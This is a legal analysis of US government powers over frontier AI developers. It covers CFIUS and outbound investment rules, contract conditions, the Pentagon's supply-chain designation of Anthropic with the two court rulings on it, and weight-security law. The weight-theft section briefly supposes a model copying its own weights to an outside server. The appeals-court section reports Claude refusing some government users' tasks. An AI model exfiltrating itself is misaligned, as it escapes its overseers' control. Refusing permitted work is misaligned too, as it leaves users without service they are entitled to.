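Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the President stop a foreigner from buying into an American company without declaring the emergency that IEEPA requires. He acts on advice from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The Treasury Department chairs the committee, which also includes the Defense, Commerce, State, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments. Section 721 has no expiry date, so CFIUS could keep working if most of the Act lapsed in December. A newer program restricts American investment in foreign AI companies.

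### Which investments CFIUS covers

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important company matters, and the rules don't require a minimum shareholding. A fund with 15 percent of the shares could have control if it also had the right to choose the chief executive.

Before 2018, CFIUS could not review smaller stakes that gave the investor no control. Bullock and colleagues describe a Pentagon report that warned that Chinese investors were using such stakes to gain access to the technology of American startups, including AI startups. Congress responded with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. The act extended review to some minority stakes and, as the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney notes, introduced mandatory filings.

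CFIUS can now review a minority stake in a company that works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data if the investor gains one of three rights. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, these are access to important non-public technical information, a board seat or observer, and a part in the company's substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. A foreign fund that buys 5 percent of a developer and receives only its financial reports has none of these rights, so CFIUS cannot review the purchase.

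### From filing to decision

Most filings are voluntary, but investors must file at least 30 days before closing in two situations. The first is when a foreign government owns 49 percent or more of an investor that is acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business. The second is when the business has critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the second rule applies to businesses that design, test or develop critical technology as well as those that manufacture it.

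Investors often file voluntarily because CFIUS can normally reopen a deal it has approved only if someone gave it false information or broke an agreement. It can review a deal it has not approved years after closing, and can subpoena the parties for information. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought the Shanghai-based video app company Musical.ly in 2017 without filing. CFIUS could review the purchase because Musical.ly also did business in the United States. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest the American business.

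The parties can file either a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. Because CFIUS can still ask for a notice after a declaration, Kirkland & Ellis considers a notice increasingly the better choice for parties that cannot close without approval. A notice starts the following timetable.

| Stage | Maximum length | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | 45 days |
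| Investigation | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days | 105 days |
| President's decision | 15 days | 120 days |

The process can take longer because the first 45 days start only when CFIUS accepts the notice, and the parties can withdraw and refile if they need more time to negotiate.

If CFIUS cannot resolve a risk, it can send the deal to the President, who may prohibit it or, after closing, order the investor to sell. To do either, he must find credible evidence that the investor might act to impair national security, and that no other law except IEEPA gives him adequate power to prevent it. Courts cannot review those findings. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the appeals court in Washington held that the government must show the investor its unclassified evidence and let it respond before the President acts.

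Bullock and colleagues counted six blocked deals since 2012, three of which involved companies that made chips or chipmaking equipment. Kirkland & Ellis counted four presidential decisions across 2024 and 2025. CFIUS can also review purchases of land near military sites. In May 2024, President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell a cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and remove its equipment. A President could do the same to a foreign-owned AI data center near a military site.

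### A sovereign fund invests in a developer

Suppose a Gulf government's fund agrees to buy 6 percent of a frontier developer, in a deal that also gives the fund quarterly technical briefings on unreleased models and an observer at board meetings. These terms probably do not give the fund control, so CFIUS would have to treat the deal as a minority stake.

The developer probably counts as a sensitive business even if its models are not critical technology. CFIUS's rules cover companies that collect certain kinds of data, such as health or location records, on more than a million people, and users of a popular chatbot reveal a lot about their health. The rules also require that the investor gain certain rights, which the briefings and the observer provide, so CFIUS can review the deal.

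But the parties might not have to file, because 6 percent is below the 25 percent threshold for government investors. They would have to file if the developer also designed advanced AI chips and needed a license to export those designs to the fund's country.

Suppose CFIUS worries that the fund's government might pass what it learns to China. It could negotiate or impose conditions such as these:

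- The fund's staff may not enter the rooms or computer systems that hold weights and source code.
- The briefings must leave out training methods and security arrangements.
- The developer must encrypt its weights, log everyone who uses them and follow a security plan that CFIUS has approved.
- The developer must employ a security officer acceptable to the government, pay for an outside monitor and submit to annual audits.

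The conditions could bind the developer as well as the fund, and could protect all of the developer's weights if the fund might otherwise gain access to any of them. CFIUS can fine a company that breaks a condition up to $5 million, or more if the deal or the company's stake is worth more. Debevoise & Plimpton's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report in Context* (2025) describes one case in which a party paid $8.5 million after it organized the removal of all of a company's independent directors, which left the company without a security director or a working board committee on government security. CFIUS has said that many violations lead to no penalty.

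Under Section 721, CFIUS can impose conditions only to address a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction," and it must end or change them when the threat no longer requires them. Once the fund sold its shares, the developer could ask CFIUS to end the agreement, although its weights would be as attractive to thieves as before. The fund could also avoid review by giving up the briefings and the observer before buying the shares.

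For the same reason, CFIUS would struggle to justify an order to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. That danger does not depend on who owns 6 percent of the company. CFIUS could much more easily defend an order to test whether the fund's observer could access the model's weights.

The government can obtain more than security measures when a buyer badly wants approval. President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump allowed the purchase that June after the companies gave the government a "golden share," with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. A foreign company buying a whole AI developer might have to accept similar terms.

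Sovereign funds invest in frontier developers. Funds from Singapore and Qatar joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI. MLex (2026) reported in June that CFIUS was monitoring AI as foreign investors put money into it. CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has attached conditions to these investments.

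In a February 2025 memorandum on investment policy, President Trump disfavored long-lasting conditions, saying that agreements should generally consist of concrete steps that companies can finish by a set time. Protecting weights requires continuous work, so it does not fit that policy well. Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), published in February, sought comments on ways to streamline reviews. A sovereign fund that often invests in the United States would be a natural candidate for faster treatment.

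### Whether a frontier model is critical technology

Section 721 defines "critical" technologies mostly by reference to other federal controls, so importance alone does not make a technology critical. Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered 2025* (2025) lists weapons, nuclear technology, dangerous pathogens and toxins, certain dual-use items under export control, and emerging and foundational technologies. The last category means technologies that Commerce controls under 50 U.S.C. § 4817, a section of the export control statute.

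President Biden's Executive Order 14083 of 2022 directed CFIUS to consider how a deal might affect American leadership in AI and other fields. The order could not change the statute's definition of critical technology, so it affects how CFIUS judges a deal but not which investors have to file. Bullock and colleagues therefore overstate the order when they write that Biden used it to identify AI as a critical technology.

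Until recently, the unpublished weights of large models arguably counted as critical technology. Commerce cited regional stability for its January 2025 control on these weights, and items it controls for that reason are critical technology. The weights arguably qualified even while Commerce was not enforcing the control. Since the control ended in November 2026, no entry on the control list has covered frontier models in general.

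Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic offered another route because it relied partly on section 4817. Commerce had already used rules to control technologies under that section, including software for designing advanced chips in 2022, although an export control expert cited by the Miami Herald said the department had never used this power before. The 2026 action was new because Commerce used a letter and, as Mayer Brown points out, may have treated a model itself as controlled technology, rather than its weights or source code.

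During the 18-day restriction, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were arguably critical technology. Because the letter required a license for every foreign person, almost any foreign investor who gained one of the three rights in Anthropic might have had to file. An investor could have argued that Commerce had not properly identified the models as emerging technology before controlling them, and that a private letter is a poor basis for requiring the public to file.

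When Commerce withdrew the controls, Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). So the letter left no lasting basis for calling the two models critical technology. Commerce could create one by listing models in 0Y521, the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggested, because it controls items in that category for regional stability. A new export rule could immediately change whether a foreign investor must file, without any action by CFIUS.

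### American money in foreign AI companies

The outbound investment program began with Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2023. Its legal authority originally came from IEEPA, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. Treasury's rule, which took effect on January 2, 2025, applies to American people and companies that invest in businesses that are connected to China, Hong Kong or Macau and work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI.

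Investors must work out for themselves whether the outbound investment rule bans a deal, requires them to notify Treasury within 30 days after closing or leaves them free to proceed. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* explains that officials do not examine deals case by case, so the program has no equivalent of the CFIUS review.

An investor must notify Treasury of an investment in a foreign AI company if the company used more than 10^23 operations to train its system, or if the system is for certain uses, such as testing computer defenses or controlling robots. The rule bans the investment if training took more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 for a system trained mainly on biological sequences. It also bans investments in companies developing AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes.

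These thresholds are low for a frontier developer. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier reporting example performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so it would pass the notification threshold in about 42 minutes and the prohibition threshold in just under three days. The U.S. Department of the Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

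Congress gave the outbound investment program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, on December 18, 2025, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The COINS Act became Title VIII of the Defense Production Act and, according to Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026), lasts seven years unless Congress renews it. It extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government. Treasury has until March 13, 2027, 450 days after enactment, to issue new regulations. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) reads the statute as leaving Treasury some freedom to reconcile it with the existing rule, after public notice and comment.

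Treasury proposed those regulations on October 22, 2026, and set December 7 as the deadline for comments. The rules would drop the computing thresholds and ban covered investments in any covered foreign company that develops any AI system. Treasury argued that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can currently distinguish advanced models, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). A Chinese company that built a shopping assistant on someone else's model would count as a developer, but a company would not become a developer by using an off-the-shelf system strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes.

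The proposed ban would affect venture capital and other private investments most, because exceptions for publicly traded shares would remain, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Investors who broke the rules would face the same maximum civil penalty as under IEEPA. Treasury could also force them to sell their stake, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The 2025 rule remains in force until the new one takes effect.

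An American developer must follow the outbound rules when it invests abroad, so it could not buy a Chinese laboratory that had trained a model above the prohibition threshold. The rules do not restrict how the developer trains or sells its own models, and any notification it files with Treasury describes the foreign company's technology.

### Grades for the six functions

| Function | CFIUS, while a reviewable foreign stake exists | Outbound program, for American developers' models |
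|---|---|---|
| Require reports | Usable now | None |
| Compel tests | Usable now for security audits; otherwise arguable, but weak | None |
| Restrict exports | Usable now to keep technology from the investor | None |
| Halt training | None, except arguably at a foreign-owned data center | None |
| Secure weights | Usable now, through conditions | None |
| Take control | Arguable, for negotiated vetoes | None |

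CFIUS's grades fall to "none" for a developer with no foreign investors, or with only passive ones whose stakes CFIUS cannot review. An American developer can also refuse foreign money if it dislikes the conditions, though that might be expensive when it has a large training run to fund.

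## Conditions on federal contracts and funding

The federal government can also set terms for a developer by buying from it. A contract can bind a company that has no foreign investors, customers or staff, which export law, IEEPA and CFIUS mostly cannot do. But a company can decline the contract if it doesn't want the terms.

### The Procurement Act

The President's power over purchasing comes mainly from the 1949 Procurement Act. It lets him "prescribe policies and directives" for government buying, and its purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of procurement. Courts ask whether an order has a close enough connection, or nexus, to that purpose. Bullock and colleagues describe the test as lenient and think courts would probably uphold an order putting safety terms into all AI-related federal contracts.

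The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had made large contractors comply with his otherwise voluntary limits on wages and prices. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the order because lower costs for contractors would probably mean lower prices for the government. In 1996 the same court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labor law allowed employers to hire permanent replacements. That limit matters less for AI, since no federal statute gives developers a right to release untested models.

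One way a President's policy can enter contracts is through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which contains standard clauses for the whole government. Bullock and colleagues cite a clause on tracking ozone-depleting chemicals, which agencies had to include in contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners. Changing the FAR normally requires public comment. An agency can move faster by writing a clause into its own contracts, as Hegseth ordered in January 2026 for his "any lawful use" language.

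The White House budget office can also issue memos telling agencies which contract terms to seek. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and a budget office memo that December explained how to write these requirements into contracts. The office could issue a similar memo on terms covering security or dangerous capabilities.

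### The vaccine mandate rulings

The nexus test looked less lenient after September 2021, when President Biden required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against the coronavirus. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish work on time and at lower cost.

Three appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, ruled against the mandate at a preliminary stage. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act lets the President make the government's purchasing system efficient, and that this power does not include making contractors' workers healthier. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits relied partly on the major questions doctrine. If a small gain in efficiency were enough, a President could use contracts to regulate almost anything a large employer does.

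The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). It found the nexus sufficient and held that the major questions doctrine does not apply to the President. President Biden then ended the mandate, and the Ninth Circuit vacated its decision because the case was moot. In the 2026 tariff case, three justices applied the doctrine to a presidential order, which also weakens the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

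The President's legal case for putting safety terms in AI contracts is stronger the more closely those terms concern what the government is buying. A requirement to protect a model that runs on government systems concerns the purchase directly. A requirement covering everything the developer does would look more like the vaccine mandate for federal contractors.

### Following a clause through the supply chain

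Suppose the President ordered agencies to put these terms into every contract for a frontier model:

1. The developer gives CAISI 30 days to test each new model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and does not release the model to anyone before the testing ends.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, limits and logs access to them, and reports any theft within 72 hours.
3. The developer puts the security terms into its contracts with every company that stores or runs the weights.

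A developer that sold directly to an agency would owe all three duties. But agencies often get models through other companies. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, through partner platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In such cases, a cloud company or defense contractor signs the federal contract, and the clause would have to require that company to get the developer's written agreement. If the developer broke the agreement, the government would normally have to pursue the company it had hired.

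The cloud provider would have security duties because it runs the model's weights, but it would have nothing to test. If it refused those duties, the developer would have to move the model elsewhere or give up the contract. The security duties would also cover a repair company whose technicians could copy files from the servers, but not the electricity supplier.

Congress has told agencies to keep special clauses to a minimum when they buy commercial products, and a developer's standard subscription could count as one. Agencies may still add clauses that carry out an executive order, so such an order would help them add conditions to these purchases.

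If a company violated the conditions of its contract, the agency could withhold payment or terminate the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a company that lied about its compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's losses, plus fines.

The most vulnerable part of the clause is the ban on releasing a model "to anyone," because it would cover even models the government had no plans to buy. The government could argue that it buys much the same models as everyone else, and that a model released too early could help criminals attack its systems. The ban could also raise a free speech problem. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use health grants to make groups adopt its views on prostitution. Under that decision, the government can set conditions that define a funded program but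 not conditions that control speech outside it, so a developer could argue that publishing its weights is speech the clause cannot restrict.

The government can already require testing and security measures in contracts for the models it buys. It could arguably extend those terms to a developer's other models, but they don't bind a developer that doesn't sign.

### Grants

The President has less freedom with grants than with purchases. Bullock and colleagues explain that the power to attach conditions to grants ultimately belongs to Congress, which has the constitutional power to spend for the general welfare. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against President Trump's order to withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not authorized that condition.

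Congress can attach strict conditions to federal funding. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, companies that take federal money for chip factories must limit their expansion in China for ten years. Agencies also have some discretion in running grant programs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required recipients of federal research money to follow a framework for buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. An agency could arguably require a university laboratory to protect the weights of a model it trained with a grant, depending on the program's statute. Grants are a poor way to influence the largest developers, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

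### Land, power, computers and data

The government can also set conditions on the use of federal land, which developers may want more than federal money. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease land for AI data centers, on conditions that included security standards. President Trump revoked that order in July but kept offering land, and the Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. A lease could require guards, background checks and inspections. It could also require tests of models trained on the site, although the tests would have less to do with the land.

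Federal bodies also sell electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, approved 150 megawatts for xAI's data center in Memphis in November 2024. Its statute is about power and regional development, so the TVA would struggle to defend refusing electricity to a developer because of how it tests its models.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers and scientific data. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to connect them and give outside partners access under security rules. The largest developers have plenty of computing power, so the data is probably the better inducement to accept federal conditions. Some of it, such as the results of nuclear weapons research, is unavailable anywhere else. A department can already use an agreement to require a developer to secure any model trained on such data.

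### How much the business is worth

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Bloomberg put at $16.8 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

The Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same maximum value in 2025. Direct business with civilian agencies was even smaller at first because Anthropic offered them Claude for $1 that August. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

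These figures leave out customers that are government contractors. Anthropic told the court in California that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." This is the company's own estimate, and a large loss helped its case. Even so, the government could clearly cut far more of Anthropic's revenue by influencing the company's customers than by ending its own purchases.

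### The Pentagon's demand

The dispute over Claude began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put the model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop every usage restriction except those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

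The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a say in lawful military operations. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. That would be a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

At the February 24 meeting where Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, he also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei publicly refused his terms two days later. In a social media post on February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct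 any commercial activity with Anthropic."

The formal determination is dated March 3, and its reasoning came from a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains exposed military computers to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

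| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Who can use it | Defense officials | The head of any executive agency |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Against the Pentagon, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |
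| Position in late November 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Contractors must look for Claude in the software they use and may have to certify that they have removed it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The section 4713 order does not stop Anthropic from selling to the public or defense contractors from using Claude in unrelated commercial work.

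Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. It claimed that the government had punished it for its public statements, denied it a fair chance to respond, exceeded its authority under the statutes and acted without good reason. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the President's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

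### The ruling in California

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his post, and Michael had treated the company's hostility in the press as part of the risk in his memo. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. But Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, and nobody had called it a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

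The evidence of a sabotage risk was also weak. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later backed away from this claim. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon and its contractors also tested each new model before using it, and nothing in the record explained why those tests would be inadequate.

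The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, that the Pentagon had not followed required procedures, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Anthropic lost its claim that the President's directive violated the separation of powers. It won against most of the civilian agencies under a law that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

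Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, thinks the ruling gave too little weight to the Pentagon's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its products.

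### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit accepted much of that argument on September 25, when it upheld the other designation 2–1. The case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, even if its motives are good. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that he distinguished section 3252 as narrower.

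The majority cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system might "fail to engage" when needed. It rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It was satisfied on due process because Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards.

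The two courts were partly considering different stages, before and after delivery. Anthropic cannot change Claude after delivery, but it decides beforehand how to train it. The majority's concern about training is therefore valid, though little evidence supported it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

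A larger problem with the majority's reading is that almost any developer could count as manipulating its product, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company openly building in safety limits. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a threat, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

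On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending on November 20.

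### Barring contractors from dealing with a developer

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity resembles an idea in the LawAI memo. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could influence developers that take no federal money by barring its contractors and grantees from doing business with companies that refuse its safety terms. They call this novel and aggressive but think it would probably survive in court.

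An agency could probably impose a narrow condition that forbids a contractor to use an untested model in government work, because the model would be part of what the government was buying. The D.C. Circuit's ruling supports such a limit when the agency can show a supply-chain risk.

A ban on all dealings would be much harder to defend. Judge Lin held that Hegseth's version exceeded his authority under section 3252, which does not let him make all defense contractors stop working with a company. Her ruling does not decide what the Procurement Act allows, but the nexus would be weak. If an aircraft manufacturer used a developer's chatbot to answer customers' questions about commercial jets, banning that use would do little for the cost or quality of military aircraft. The courts that rejected the vaccine mandate would probably reject such a ban too.

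In 2018 Congress imposed a ban of this kind by statute, prohibiting agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms, even if they use it only in work unrelated to the government. This suggests that the President would need a statute too. Without one, a complete ban on dealings is arguable at best, and Bullock and colleagues were too confident about its chances.

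The idea is attractive because it could hurt a developer far more than losing a federal contract would. A large cloud provider that had to choose between its federal customers and one developer might drop the developer, which could then struggle to train or sell its models. A ban that strong would probably be challenged in court quickly.

### Exclusion as a penalty

The designation worried customers well beyond the Pentagon. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Other developers therefore have reason to hesitate before refusing a contract term, whether the term weakens safeguards, as in this case, or strengthens them.

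Exclusion did not make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company was still fighting the designation in November. Its revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, although Judge Lin's injunction had by then blocked the broadest measures. The government also had reasons to keep working with the company. The National Security Agency and NASA began using its Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order.

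The government could refuse to buy from a developer until the developer agreed to testing. Designating the developer a supply-chain risk would add pressure, but it would also end the contract through which officials could require testing and security for model weights. The developer could still train models and sell them to the public without meeting either requirement.

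## Securing model weights

Federal officials can use a contract to require a developer to guard its model weights, but only if the developer signs it. Some federal laws punish people who steal weights, and others stop developers from sending them abroad. Almost no federal law requires developers to protect their weights well.

### Punishing theft

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to protect. Unpublished weights easily fit that definition. A thief faces up to ten years in prison, or 15 if he meant to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors can charge a foreigner who stayed abroad if part of the crime took place in the United States, but they would still have to arrest him.

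The Act probably also covers models that a developer keeps for its own use, which was doubtful until 2012. That year an appeals court threw out the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs's trading software. At the time, the Act protected only products made for the market, and the bank used the software internally. Congress responded by extending the Act to products and services that a company uses in commerce.

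The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who break into computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that it does not apply to someone who misuses files he is entitled to open. A hacker who copied weights from outside would therefore violate both this act and the federal trade secrets law, while an engineer who copied weights he worked with every day would violate only the trade secrets law.

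Prosecutors have used the trade secrets law in an AI case. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account over about a year. If he had taken weights, a foreign laboratory could have been running the model long before the trial. Both statutes also apply only to people, so they would be little use if a model copied its own weights to an outside server.

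The "reasonable measures" requirement gives developers some reason to guard their weights, because a company that doesn't could lose trade secret protection. But it does not let an official order a company to improve its security.

### Keeping weights in the country

Commerce can stop a developer from sending unpublished weights to restricted foreign users. However, it deleted its general control on weights in November 2026, and the deemed export rule may not cover weights. Rozenshtein warns that a control on foreign employees' access could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model. Export licensing also doesn't stop thieves, because it works only on people who apply for licenses.

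A Justice Department rule comes closer to a security standard. Since April 2025, it has required companies to meet security requirements written by CISA if they give employees, vendors or investors linked to China and several other countries access to large sets of Americans' personal data. The rule rests on IEEPA. The President could arguably use the same statute to order a similar rule for weights, though developers would invoke its exemption for information. A developer could also avoid such a rule by having no employees, vendors or investors linked to those countries.

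### Classified contracts

The National Industrial Security Program requires companies that handle classified information for the government to vet staff, look for employees who might leak secrets, keep classified files in approved rooms and on approved computers, and accept inspections. A company can join only if an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for work that requires classified access, so officials cannot enroll an AI developer just because its security worries them.

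These rules would suit valuable weights, but they protect only classified information. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance, for example, did not make the weights of its commercial models classified. The government would almost certainly treat weights trained on classified data as classified, however, because models can reproduce parts of their training data.

### Cybersecurity rules for defense contractors

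Defense contractors must also protect certain sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of weapons. A standard contract clause requires them to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. But the government's definition of this information covers what a company holds on its own systems only if it came from an agency or the company created it for one, so the weights of an ordinary commercial model are not covered.

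The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). On July 13, 2026, it relaxed those checks by suspending a phase that would have started in November (Department of War, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments from current and new contracts. Contractors must still assess themselves and meet their underlying security duties, according to Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026).

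One reason for the pause was the cost to small firms. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told Congress he was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment. A frontier developer could easily afford that, so the Pentagon could keep outside assessments for AI developers while exempting small contractors such as machine shops.

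Congress has already told the Pentagon to write security rules for AI contractors. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires a framework for physical security and cybersecurity that expressly includes model weights and addresses theft, tampering and disloyal employees. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for work such as intelligence and military command. The Pentagon must then impose the framework on companies that develop, store or host AI for it.

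The framework applies to AI systems "acquired by" the Pentagon and the components involved in developing them. If a developer made a special version of its commercial model for the military, the original model's weights could count as one of those components. The Pentagon could then require the developer to protect those weights, which the developer also uses to serve the public. This reasoning would not cover a separate model that the Pentagon had never bought.

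Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC For AI?*, 2026). It required only a status update by June 16, 2026. CMMC, which began with the fiscal 2020 defense act, was not final until autumn 2025. The Pentagon must also weigh better security against the harm of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (*The NDAA*, 2026) doubt that the Pentagon will give security enough weight, because Hegseth wrote in a January strategy memo that "speed wins." No published contract rule appears to have implemented section 1513 by early December 2026, so the power to protect weights under it remains arguable.

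Civilian agencies have a newer rule, a contract clause on language models issued in September by the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies when government data goes into a model or comes out of it. Contractors must safeguard that data and report incidents, but the clause doesn't impose a general duty to secure the developer's weights.

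### CISA and the FTC

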